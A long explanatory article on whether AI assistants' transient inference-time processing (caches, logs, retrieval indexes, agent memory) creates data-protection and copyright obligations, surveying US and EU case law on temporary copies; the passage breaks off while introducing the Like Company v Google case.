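# Whether transient processing by AI systems should carry data and content obligations

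## What does an AI system keep when it reads something to answer a question?

Transient processing is the handling of information that a computer holds only while it carries out a task, then deletes or overwrites. Ordinary computing depends on it. A browser makes a temporary copy of every page it displays, and the equipment that carries an email across the internet holds each piece of the message for a fraction of a second. An AI assistant does something similar when it opens a web page or document, uses the text to produce an answer, and then no longer needs it. This happens at inference time, when a trained model runs to answer a request. Training happens earlier, when a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using a very large body of text.

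Much of what AI assistants read while answering a question describes identifiable people or belongs to someone. It is therefore an open question whether a company whose system reads such material for a few seconds owes anything to the people described, or to the authors and publishers who produced it. Legislators and judges have reached different answers to older versions of this question in copyright law, internet intermediary rules and privacy law. Any answer for AI depends first on how much of the material remains after the user has the reply.

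For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a local newspaper article about a named doctor and compare it with an email in the user's inbox. The article covers a complaint about the doctor's treatment of patients, and the email comes from a relative whom the doctor once treated. The doctor and the relative take no part in the conversation and will probably never learn of it. The newspaper may see only that something visited its page.

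### From the request to the answer

The model is one part of an AI assistant. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) guidance for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. Answering a request doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so anything the assistant keeps is stored in the software around the model.

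That software first fetches the material. The model produces an instruction to open the newspaper's page, and a program carries it out by visiting the site or taking a copy from a search engine's store. A live visit can leave a record outside the assistant. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers the business interface to the company's Claude models, says that website publishers may keep the addresses that its fetching tool requests. For the email, the program searches for matching messages through a mailbox connection that the user authorised earlier.

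The software then parses the page, removing menus, advertisements and code and keeping the text of the article. It does much the same with the email, whose quoted thread may include messages from people who never wrote to the user.

The software then splits both texts into tokens, which are common sequences of characters. The EDPS gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes "token" and "ization". Each token has a number, and software can generally turn the numbers back into the original text, so the article still exists in full at this point, in another encoding. The tokens go into the context window, the text a model can work with during one request, alongside the user's question and the provider's instructions.

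In each layer, the model produces two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To work out what comes next, it produces a third list, the query *q*, for the current position and compares it with the key *k* of each token so far. In the standard design, token *i* receives the weight exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all those tokens, where *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in memory in a key-value cache.

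The cache takes up far more memory than the text it is computed from. In a model with 80 layers, where each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token, at two bytes per number, a token takes up about 330 kilobytes. A 1,000-word newspaper article, or roughly 1,300 tokens, would fill more than 400 megabytes, while its text would fit into about six kilobytes. Nobody could read the article by looking at these numbers, but the model computed all of them from it.

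The model writes its answer one token at a time, using the cache at each step. The answer is new text, and it carries facts about the doctor and the relative from the context window to the user's screen. Once the answer is complete, the server can release the memory, and later requests overwrite it. If nothing else happened, the article and the email would stay in the system for only seconds or minutes.

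### What stays behind

Because computing the cache takes a lot of computation, providers often keep it for a while in case the next request begins with the same text, a practice called prompt caching. If the user follows up by asking which of two dates is right, the assistant sends the whole conversation back to the model, including the article and email, and the model reuses the stored numbers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calculates that processing a long opening shared by ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without caching.

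OpenAI stores the key-value numbers, not the tokens. On its newer models, customers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. OpenAI says that choosing 12 hours does not set a deadline for deletion, but a separate 24-hour maximum applies. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, with one hour available at a higher price, and each reuse restarts that period. An article that people keep asking about could therefore stay cached well beyond the stated period.

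Key-value caches described as "in memory" may be stored elsewhere. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about computer storage, lists four places they can be kept: the graphics processor's memory, the server's main memory, local disk and remote storage. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, moves cached numbers to storage on the local machine when memory fills up. Caches can also leak information. An outsider who shares one may be able to submit guesses and learn from the cache's response whether someone else had sent the same text.

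For an ordinary user, the conversation history matters more than any cache. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and the company then removes it within 30 days unless it has already unlinked the chat from the user or has security or legal reasons to keep it. Data from a connected app such as Gmail stays with the conversation that used it, even after the user disconnects the app, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

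Google's defaults differ, but the effect is similar. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. If the user turns off activity saving, Google keeps chats for 72 hours. It also disconnects Gmail, so the user in the example would have to paste in the email.

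Material that a system reads to answer a question can also enter training through the answer. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, but it makes an exception for data that appears in ChatGPT's response, unless the user has switched off model improvement. A summary of the relative's email would fall under that exception. Anthropic may keep de-identified consumer chats for up to five years if the user agrees to their use for training, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

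Providers also keep logs, mainly to detect misuse. OpenAI generates them by default for all use of its business interface. They may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a risk of harm requires it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it also usually deletes business customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. When its safety systems flag a conversation on a consumer product, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

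### Indexes, agents and memory

So far the assistant has looked up one page and one message, but many systems first search a larger collection. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes it in *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025) as feeding documents from an external source into the system without changing the underlying model. Google calls its web version grounding. In Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, a grounded result is a response that Google generates from the user's prompt, the customer's context and results from Google's search engine.

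To retrieve text, an AI system needs something to search, such as a search index or a vector index. A search index is a stored catalogue of pages, typically with copies of their text, which a search company builds before anyone asks a question. A vector index allows search by meaning. Software cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest. These go into the context window like any other text.

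The same provider may index one source and not another. Mistral AI's *Do you store my Connectors data on your servers?* explains that the company's assistant reads Gmail live and does not persistently store what it finds, whereas its business connectors for Google Drive and Microsoft SharePoint copy files into an index on its servers. Similarly, an ordinary Google connection in ChatGPT does not automatically create a personal index, but a workplace administrator can set one up for Google Drive.

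An AI agent can extend processing in a different way. It is a system built on a model that takes several steps for a user, such as opening pages, reading files or sending messages. Asked about the doctor, an agent might open the article, follow a link to a regulator's register, search the mailbox twice and draft a reply to the relative. Each step adds text to the context, and no one has to be waiting for the result. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so the relative's next email could trigger the reading automatically.

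Agents, and increasingly ordinary assistants, also have memory, which consists of notes that the software saves in one session and gives to the model in another. OpenAI distinguishes saved memories from information that ChatGPT derives from past chats. When a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days. Memory may draw on connected apps, and it has to be deleted separately from the chat or the index. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company has offered developers a memory tool that stores the notes on the customer's own computers, where they remain even though the provider keeps nothing.

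The table brings together the periods that providers published as of late 2026.

| Store | What it could hold in the example | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Article and email as tokens and key-value numbers | Seconds or minutes, until the response is complete |
| Prompt cache | Key-value numbers computed from both texts | Anthropic: 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed on use. OpenAI: from 30 minutes up to 24 hours on newer models |
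| Conversation history | Question, answer and the email data used | OpenAI and Anthropic: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Google: 18 months by default |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Prompt, response, classifier verdicts | OpenAI: up to 30 days by default. Anthropic: up to 2 years for flagged consumer chats |
| Search index | The newspaper's page | As long as the operator keeps the page. OpenAI offers a cache-only search mode without stating how old its copies may be |
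| Vector index | Passages from the user's files, with their number lists | OpenAI: until the customer deletes the store. Mistral AI: while the connector is active, with deletions at the source typically carried over within 10 minutes |
| Agent memory | A note that the user is following a complaint about the doctor | OpenAI: saved memories until the user deletes them. Anthropic: transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them |

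### Three meanings of "only at inference time"

A provider could describe nearly all of these arrangements as processing the material only at inference time, a phrase that covers at least three situations.

Calling the processing transient is most accurate when nothing is kept after the response. Businesses can come close to this by signing up for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts or outputs after delivering the answer, but some models and tools are excluded. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so its original version of the promise excludes them unless it expressly authorises their use. Recent versions of its page-fetching tool are also excluded by default, because they run code to filter pages and the containers for that code can hold data for up to 30 days. A newer arrangement lets large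 customers use the excluded models without Anthropic storing the conversations, but the data it needs for safety checks is kept in the customer's storage instead.

AI systems often keep traces for minutes or days after answering, such as a prompt cache that expires after an hour, a 72-hour copy of a Gemini chat, or a 30-day log. The provider has not added the material to a lasting collection and may never look at it again. But until the traces expire, the provider, or someone who breaks into its systems or obtains a court order, could find out what the user asked and what the system read. An ordinary saved chat is harder to call transient because it remains indefinitely unless the user acts. Saved chats are also the default for consumers, so they are hard to treat as an exception.

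In the remaining case, the system briefly consults a lasting index. The model may hold a passage for two seconds, and a record of this would be accurate, even though the index has held the newspaper's article for months. Any rule based on duration would therefore apply very differently depending on whether it counts the index and the reading as one activity or two.

### Duties to the people described and duties to authors

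The request could carry data obligations, which protect the people the material describes, and content obligations, which protect those who wrote or published it.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In the example, this includes the doctor's name and the complaint, the relative's medical history, and the fact that this user is asking. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines processing as any operation on such data, including reading and erasing, and protects health information more strictly than most personal data.

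Data protection law assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. According to the EDPS, deciding essentials such as the type of data collected and how long the processing lasts is enough to make an organisation a controller, so choosing a retention period can be evidence of control. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its business interface, which would normally leave the controller's duties with the business that built the assistant. For the consumer version of Gemini, Google sets out its own legal grounds. For example, it states that summarising an email from a named contact involves processing personal data about others, and that it relies on legitimate interests to do so.

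The first data duty is to have a legal basis of this kind. The others include notifying the people concerned, giving them access to the data on request, erasing it in certain circumstances, and securing it against theft or misuse. Quick deletion makes security easier because there is less to steal, but it can make access harder. If the doctor asks what the assistant read last Tuesday, the provider may have nothing to show. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) note that, in systems built on language models, a lack of accessible data traces may limit people's ability to exercise their rights.

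Content duties are owed to the newspaper and its journalist. They may include getting permission, paying for use, and respecting a refusal, such as an instruction on the newspaper's site telling automated visitors to stay away. The central concept is reproduction, which means copying a work or a protected part of it. Fetching, parsing and caching all produce something that could count as a reproduction, and legislators have set different rules for short-lived copies. Services that handle other people's content can sometimes rely on a safe harbour, a statutory protection from liability that applies only while the service meets listed conditions, such as removing material promptly after a complaint.

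Neither group can waive the other's claims, so a licence from the newspaper does not remove the doctor's. The relative may have both kinds of claim over the email, because they wrote it and it describes their health.

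## How did copyright law come to treat short-lived copies differently?

The newspaper's claim against an AI assistant depends first on whether holding an article in memory for a few seconds counts as reproducing it. This question hardly came up under early copyright statutes, because a copy was a printed book or an engraving that lasted until someone destroyed it. Broadcasters were among the first to make many copies that they meant to throw away.

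### Recordings that broadcasters had to destroy

A radio station that has permission to broadcast a concert may want to record it first and play it at a better hour. Under Article 11bis(3) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, permission to broadcast does not normally include permission to record. Since 1948, the article has also let each member country make its own rules for "ephemeral recordings", which a broadcaster makes with its own equipment and uses for its own broadcasts.

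The United States joined the convention only in 1989 but had already adopted a similar rule in section 112 of its Copyright Act of 1976. The U.S. House of Representatives' report on the Act, *Copyright Law Revision (House Report No. 94-1476)*, justified the rule by the practical needs of broadcasting. A station entitled to transmit a work, other than a film or other audiovisual work, may make one copy of the programme. It may use that copy only for its own local transmissions or for archives and security, and may not make further copies from it. Unless the copy goes into an archive, the station must destroy it within six months of the first broadcast. Government bodies and nonprofits that make certain educational transmissions may make up to thirty copies and keep them for seven years.

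A recording that a broadcast station keeps for six months is a copy under any definition. Congress exempted it because the station already had the right to broadcast the work and the recording only helped it do so. The six-month limit kept stations from using the recording for other purposes, such as selling it.

Computers made the problem harder, because a computer copies a work whenever someone uses it. In 1996 the countries negotiating a new treaty at the World Intellectual Property Organization considered a draft article on temporary copies but dropped it when they could not agree. They adopted a statement that storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction, but left open how long the storage has to last. A paper published by SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, argues that the Berne Convention had already settled the point, because its reproduction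 right covers copying "in any manner or form" and a work in a computer's working memory is stable enough for someone to communicate it or copy it again. If so, a country may make exceptions for short-lived copies but may not rule that they aren't reproductions. American courts have ruled that some short-lived copies don't count as copies, while the EU chose to make an exception for them.

### The American test: how long the copy lasts

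The 1976 Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed. A work is fixed when its embodiment is stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it "for a period of more than transitory duration". A U.S. House committee wrote that it meant to exclude images projected briefly on a screen and works "captured momentarily" in a computer's memory. Neither the statute nor the committee defined "transitory duration" in seconds or minutes.

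The first important case on short-lived copies concerned computer repairs. MAI Systems made computers and licensed the software that ran on them, and Peak Computer repaired those machines for customers. To find a fault, a Peak technician switched the computer on, which loaded MAI's operating system into random access memory (RAM), the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. MAI argued that this copied the program and that its licences did not let customers authorise outsiders to do so. Peak replied, in a passage reproduced by Digital Law Online, that the version in RAM was not fixed. In 1993 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sided with MAI. The technician had been able to read the system's error log and diagnose the problem, and the court took this as enough to show that the program was fixed. It quoted the phrase about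 transitory duration but did not discuss how long a transitory period might be.

The ruling let computer makers use the copyright in their software to shut out independent repairers. Congress responded in 1998 with section 117(c), part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It allows the owner or lessee of a machine to let someone switch it on for maintenance or repair, even though this copies a program, if the machine lawfully contains an authorised copy. The repairer must use the new copy for nothing else and destroy it as soon as the work is finished. The repairer may not use programs that the machine does not need in order to start, apart from the copying that happens at switch-on.

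Congress again exempted a copy because of its purpose and left the definition of a copy unchanged. The exemption covered only programs loaded for repair. Marybeth Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, told a House subcommittee that opponents of a wider exemption read this narrow wording as confirmation that copies in RAM fall under the reproduction right (*Statement of Marybeth Peters*, 2001). She counted at least nine other courts that had followed the MAI decision.

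The 1998 Act also ordered a study of the subject. The resulting *DMCA Section 104 Report* (2001), from the U.S. Copyright Office, concluded that a reproduction in RAM counts as a copy if it lasts long enough for someone to perceive, copy or communicate the work.

Music streaming players keep a few seconds of a song in a buffer, a small area of memory that smooths out gaps in delivery. Webcasters already paid for the performance, and they feared that music owners would demand a further royalty for the buffer copy. Under the Office's test the owners had a claim, because any working buffer holds the music long enough for the player to read it. The Office did not want them to succeed, and it thought the webcasters had a strong case under fair use, the American defence that weighs four factors. The copying was commercial and transformed nothing, but it served a licensed performance, so the Office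 counted its purpose in the webcasters' favour. The creative nature of music counted against them. So did the copying of the entire song, although the Office gave this little weight because streaming cannot work otherwise. Harm to the market for the music was minimal or nonexistent, which counted strongly for the webcasters.

The Office also thought a case-by-case defence was a poor basis for planning a business. It asked Congress to exempt buffer copies in licensed music streaming, though not incidental copies in general. Peters said the buffer copies "have no independent economic significance", a phrase the EU had written into a legal test that May. Congress did not enact the exemption in that form.

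The question returned to court when Cablevision, a cable television company, planned a video recorder that needed no box in the customer's home. Customers would record programmes with their remote controls, and the company would store them on its own hard disks. The system split off a second stream of every channel and ran it through two buffers before anyone had asked for a recording. One buffer held at most 1.2 seconds of programming. The other held at most 0.1 seconds of each channel while the server checked whether any customer wanted the programme. If nobody did, new data overwrote the old. The trial court found that the buffers copied the programmes because, in aggregate, they reproduced everything Cablevision carried.

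The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, reversed that ruling in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). Judge John Walker, writing for the court, read the definition of "fixed" as containing two requirements. A medium must embody the work so that someone can perceive or reproduce it, and must do so for more than a transitory period. The buffers met the embodiment requirement because every second of each programme passed through them, though Walker thought the answer might be different if a buffer held only a single second of a much longer work. The buffers failed the duration requirement because no data stayed in them for longer than 1.2 seconds before the system automatically overwrote it.

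The Second Circuit read the earlier MAI decision as establishing only that RAM can embody a program. The parties there had apparently not argued about duration, and the program had probably stayed in memory for at least several minutes. The court dismissed the Copyright Office's test more bluntly. If a copy counts whenever it lasts long enough for someone to copy it, the statute's words about transitory duration would have no effect. The court thought the television companies had made the same mistake when they argued that the data lasted long enough for Cablevision to reproduce them.

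The court considered the whole programme as it streamed through the buffer when it assessed embodiment, but each bit separately when it assessed duration. If it had assessed duration by the whole programme too, the buffer would have counted as holding part of a half-hour cartoon for half an hour. The court did not explain the difference, but a fair defence is that no one could have taken more than 1.2 seconds of programming from the buffer at any moment.

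The definition mattered more than usual because Cablevision had waived any fair use defence and the television companies had limited their claim to direct infringement, which left the court no other way to consider the purpose of the buffers. The court called its inquiry "necessarily fact-specific" and warned that other factors could change the analysis.

Recordings did stay on the hard disks, and nobody disputed that they were copies. The Second Circuit held that the customer made them, just as a customer makes the copies on a shop's photocopier. The court distinguished Cablevision's system, which obeyed commands automatically, from a shop whose employees do the copying on request. A company in Cablevision's position might still be liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. This part of the ruling does not depend on how long a copy lasts, and for services that copy on a user's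 command it may matter more than the part about buffers.

American cases give little guidance on copies that last between 1.2 seconds and several minutes. In 1994, a federal court in Virginia suggested that a program might not be fixed if the user shut the computer down "within seconds or fractions of a second", while "minutes or longer" was enough. The Second Circuit agreed with this reasoning. An AI model's working memory can last less than 1.2 seconds, more than several minutes, or anywhere in between.

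Another appeals court had read the definition less mechanically. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), the Fourth Circuit considered a website where property brokers posted listings, some with CoStar's photographs. The court said that "transitory" describes a copy's status as well as how long it lasts. A provider does not fix data that pass through its memory only as part of transmitting them for a user, because those data are in transition. Stanford CIS (2008), a law school centre for internet law, described this as an indirect disagreement with the MAI decision. *CoStar* makes purpose part of the definition, which brings it closer to the European approach than any other American ruling.

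American courts more often consider a copy's purpose through fair use. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), the owner of a collection of photographs argued that internet users infringed its copyright when their browsers automatically cached infringing pages. Without deciding whether cached pages are copies, the Ninth Circuit considered the caching a fair use because it has little effect on the market for the photographs and copies no more than it needs to make browsing faster. This protects the user, but only after a court has weighed the facts.

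### The European test: what the copy is for

The EU settled the definition of reproduction in its 2001 copyright directive, the InfoSoc Directive. Article 2 gives authors the right to authorise or prohibit any reproduction, "temporary or permanent", by any means and in any form. A buffer of a tenth of a second therefore contains a reproduction if it holds enough of the work. Article 5(1) exempts some of these reproductions, and it is the only exception in the directive that every member state had to adopt. This exception makes the copying lawful, whereas the safe harbours for caches and conduits only limit liability. According to the directive's preamble, Article 5(1) is meant to allow browsing and caching.

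The Court of Justice of the European Union divides the exemption into five conditions:

1. The act of reproduction is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its sole purpose is to enable either an intermediary's transmission in a network between third parties or a lawful use of the work.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

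A copy has to meet all five conditions. The Court listed them in *Infopaq International v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), known as *Infopaq I*, and said it would read them strictly because the exception limits a general right.

Infopaq was a Danish media-monitoring company that found and summarised newspaper articles for its customers. Its staff scanned the newspapers, and software turned the page images into searchable text and deleted the images. The software then searched the text for words that customers had chosen, stored each match with the five words on either side, deleted the rest of the text, and printed the eleven words. The Danish newspaper publishers' association objected that all this needed permission. Except for the printing, the process fairly closely resembles an AI system fetching a page, parsing it and extracting what the user wanted.

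The Court first held that even eleven words can be a reproduction in part if they express the author's own intellectual creation. It then defined "transient" without setting a fixed time limit. A copy is transient if it lasts no longer than the technological process needs to finish properly, and if the process deletes it without human intervention once it has served its function. The image and text files could meet this definition, but the printout could not, because the paper would last until somebody threw it away. Because of that final copy, the exemption did not cover the process as a whole.

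Courts came to read the same conditions more leniently for copies made by web browsers. Meltwater, another monitoring service, sent its customers reports with headlines and short extracts from online news. British newspapers wanted the customers to have a licence to read those reports on Meltwater's website, since reading a page puts one copy on the screen and another in the browser's cache on the hard disk. The English Court of Appeal agreed with the newspapers. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, but it referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice because the answer would affect everyone who uses the internet.

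In *Public Relations Consultants Association v Newspaper Licensing Agency* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the on-screen and cached copies made when a user views a web page met the conditions at issue. Both are temporary, since the screen copy disappears when the user leaves the page and other material normally replaces the cached copy after a while. The screen copy is transient because it lasts only while the browser displays the page. It is transient even though a person has to close the page, because the deletion that follows is automatic.

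A cached page can outlive the visit by days or weeks, which made "transient" harder to apply, so the Court relied instead on the alternative word, "incidental". This covers a copy that neither exists nor has a purpose independently of the technological process. A long-lived cache can qualify if it only serves browsing. Both copies were also integral and essential. A browser can display a page without a cache, but the internet could not handle the volume of traffic if nobody cached anything. "Essential" here means that the process would not work properly and efficiently without the copy, which is much weaker than strict necessity.

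The Court had already relaxed the "integral and essential" condition when the Danish dispute returned to it in 2012. In its order, *Infopaq II*, it held that a person may start the process by hand, as Infopaq's staff did when they fed pages into the scanner, and that the copy may be made at any stage of the process.

The same order held that a use is lawful if the rightholder has authorised it or the law does not restrict it. Copyright law did not restrict writing summaries of newspaper articles, so copies made solely to make that work more efficient could meet the lawful-use condition even though the newspapers had not consented. A company may therefore rely on the exemption even if the publisher whose text it copies objects.

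The Court had already applied this in *Football Association Premier League v QC Leisure* (2011), which concerned English pubs that showed live matches using cheaper foreign decoder cards. The decoder held successive fragments of the broadcast in its memory, and the television displayed them. Together these fragments could amount to a reproduction, but their only purpose was to enable reception of the broadcast. Copyright does not restrict receiving a broadcast and watching it in private, and EU law did not allow a ban on the foreign cards. The pubs did need permission to show the matches to their customers, because that was a communication to the public. The Court thus assessed the copy separately from the later use, so a copy could be lawful even if the later use infringed copyright.

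The Court refused the exemption in *Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017), usually called *Filmspeler* after the product. A Dutch trader sold a media player with preinstalled software that led buyers to websites streaming films without permission. The player made only fleeting copies during streaming, much as a browser does. But the Court found that these copies did not serve a lawful use, because buyers deliberately and knowingly accessed a free and unauthorised offer, which was the product's main attraction. It also found that the practice would displace lawful sales and so conflict with the normal exploitation of films, which Article 5(5) of the directive separately forbids. Because the Court relied on what the buyers knew, the ruling does not settle whether the exemption covers someone who unknowingly opens an infringing page.

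The condition that a copy have no independent economic significance has required the most explanation from the Court. Nearly every useful copy has some economic value, since it gives someone access to a work. In the Premier League case, the Court therefore counted only value beyond what the user gets from the lawful use. The decoder's fragments had no such additional value, because they were an inseparable part of reception and the viewer was not aware of them.

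*Infopaq II* turned this into a test with two branches. First, a copy has independent significance if its maker is likely to profit from exploiting the temporary copy itself. Second, it has independent significance if the copying changes the work, because the process then no longer helps anyone use the work in its original form. Scanning let Infopaq produce its summaries faster and more cheaply, but the Court accepted that a more efficient lawful use may bring higher profits, so savings alone are not enough. The line between saving money on a use and earning money from a copy is harder to draw when customers pay for the scanning itself than when a company uses a scanner internally.

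### Copies on platform servers

The limits of the exemption came before the Court again in *Austro-Mechana*, a case about video and music platforms. Two Austrian collecting societies represent the same musicians. AKM licenses communication to the public, and austro mechana licenses reproduction. When a user uploads a video containing music, the platform's server automatically stores a copy so that other people can watch it. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires platforms to get permission to communicate such uploads to the public, but it does not mention reproduction. The Austrian courts asked whether the server copy needs a separate licence.

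Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, one of the Court's independent advisers, gave his opinion on 26 March 2026. According to IE-Forum's *Technisch noodzakelijke serverkopieën bij platforms zijn reproducties* (2026), he concluded that the server copies are reproductions and fall outside Article 5(1), because they may remain on the servers for a long time. Rosati (2026), in *AG Emiliou advises CJEU to rule that OCSSPs' authorization under Article 17*, emphasises his related point that whether a copy is a reproduction does not, in principle, depend on whether it is merely incidental to the communication, technically and economically. Emiliou confined his analysis to content-sharing platforms, but Rosati, who approves of the opinion, thinks it offers a pointer for the dispute over copying in AI training.

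Emiliou concluded that an Article 17 licence covers the platform's copy of an uploaded video because the copy is subordinate to showing the video, even though this did not exempt it under Article 5(1). Uploading, storing and showing a video form one process that starts when the user presses a button, so in his view permission to communicate the video necessarily covers the copy that makes this possible. Otherwise a platform with an Article 17 licence could still face claims over copies its servers must make. He added that rightholders can negotiate the value of the reproduction right as part of the single licence.

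The Court gave judgment before mid-November and largely followed him. Krempl (2026), in *EuGH*, reports that the judges classified storage on a platform's servers as reproduction but required no separate licence, because storage is technically necessary for the communication that follows. The same applies to the copies users make when uploading, as long as those copies are functionally linked to the later communication. As Krempl describes it, the ruling rests on Article 17 and so does not add to the exemption for temporary copies.

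In a press release, *EuGH-Urteil schwächt Rechte der Kunstschaffenden in Europa* (APA-OTS, 2026), the collecting society AKM said that the Court had deprived the reproduction right of its independence. It predicted that platforms would stop paying austro mechana for this streaming and that musicians' total income would fall. The societies lost the case, and their forecast is untested. Emiliou's answer, that the price of one licence can include both rights, depends on whether AKM can charge more. The societies' wider complaint is harder to dismiss, because no online use works without copies, and a rule that treats the copy as part of the use it serves removes a separate right to payment wherever it applies.

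So far it applies to platforms with an Article 17 licence. AI retrieval still has to rely on the exemption for temporary copies. In his opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar treats the technical copies made during retrieval as legally relevant or freely permitted, depending on the circumstances.

### The same copies under both tests

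American and European law reach much the same result for someone reading a news site at home, but they differ over very brief copies with commercial value and longer-lasting copies with little value of their own. Suppose a company holds an article in a buffer for one second and sells something it extracts from the article. Under the Second Circuit's reading, the buffer raises no reproduction claim in the United States, however much the company earns, although a lasting output might. In the EU, the buffered copy is a reproduction, and the company has to show that the extraction is a lawful use and that it is not exploiting the copy itself. A page that stays in a browser's cache for two weeks is exempt in the EU if it only serves browsing, whereas an American court would probably call it a copy and consider fair use.

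| Copy | United States: how long does it last? | European Union: what is it for, and has it value of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Television buffer of up to 1.2 seconds | Not a copy, because its duration is transitory | A reproduction, exempt if it meets all five conditions |
| Text in working memory for several minutes | Probably a copy, so the user needs permission or a defence such as fair use | Exempt if the process needs it for that long, deletes it automatically and meets the other conditions |
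| Web page in a browser's cache for days | Probably a copy, but fair use | Exempt, because it is incidental to browsing |
| Fleeting copy of a film from a source the viewer knows to be unlawful | The source does not affect whether it is a copy | Not exempt, because it does not serve a lawful use |
| Uploaded video on a platform's server | A copy | Not exempt, but the platform's licence to communicate the video covers it |

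## Does copyright law allow an AI system to fetch and summarise a page on request?

An assistant that summarises the newspaper's article copies the text several times inside the provider's computers before showing the user a new text. Under copyright law, courts can judge these working copies separately from the answer, much as the Court of Justice allowed a pub's decoder to store fragments of a broadcast but still required permission to show the match to customers. A provider may therefore be allowed to copy the page for processing and still need permission for what it tells the user.

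### The copies made while reading

A live page fetch fits the EU's 2001 exemption for temporary copies fairly well, although the EU had browsers and caches in mind when it wrote the exemption. If an assistant opens a newspaper's page, strips out the menus, turns the text into tokens and key-value numbers, and releases the memory once it has answered, each copy is "transient" as *Infopaq I* defined the term, because software deletes it automatically when the job is done. The copies are also essential, since a model cannot summarise an article without loading it. It makes no difference that a user started the process by typing a request.

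The condition that the copies serve a lawful use is harder to apply. The closest precedent is *Infopaq II*, which accepted that copies made to speed up the writing of newspaper summaries could serve a lawful use. An AI company could argue that its system does what Infopaq's employees did, but those employees wrote the summaries themselves, while an assistant generates its answer directly from the copies. The relevant use could plausibly be either producing the answer or only reading the page. If it is producing the answer, the copies behind an infringing answer fail the condition. If it is only reading, much as it was only receiving a broadcast in the Premier League case, the copies could meet the condition even if the answer infringes.

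The comparison with browsing has the same weakness. *‘It doesn’t pay to make predictions’ or perhaps it does*, an IPKat blog post about the AI search company Perplexity, finds that AI agents raise the problems of the Meltwater dispute, where the Court held that readers need no licence to browse. But Meltwater had taken a licence for its own service, and the Court ruled only on its customers' reading. When an assistant opens a newspaper's page for a user, the provider's software reads the article and the user may never see it, so the provider's position is somewhere between that of Meltwater's customers and that of Meltwater.

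Prompt caching makes it less clear that the temporary copy lacks independent economic significance. Reusing stored key-value numbers mostly saves computation, which *Infopaq II* allows. But Anthropic charges more for the longer-lived cache, so a publisher could argue that the company profits from the copy itself by selling longer storage of something computed from the publisher's article. Anthropic could reply that it charges for computer memory, at the same price whatever the text. The reply seems stronger, because the article has no special value to the provider once the customer stops asking about it.

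The exemption does not cover a search index, which holds its copies for as long as the operator wants them. A company that answers questions from its own index needs another justification for that copy, which might be the publisher's agreement to appear in search results or the EU's exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception covers lawfully accessible works and lets the company keep its copies for as long as the mining requires, so they need not be transient. However, publishers can opt out. It is also doubtful whether summarising one article for one person counts as mining, although the wide definition doesn't clearly exclude it.

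### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

These arguments have reached the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google Ireland* (C-250/25), its first case on generative AI. Like Company runs free Hungarian news portals and earns advertising revenue in proportion to the number of visitors. It claims that Google's chatbot Gemini (formerly Bard) repeatedly copied its articles and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May 2024.

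Like Company's claim relies on the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the 2019 directive created. Like Company told the Court at the hearing that the claim does not rest on copyright in the articles, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. The press publishers' right lets publishers control how online services reproduce their publications and make them available online. It lasts for two years after publication and does not cover hyperlinks, individual words or very short extracts.

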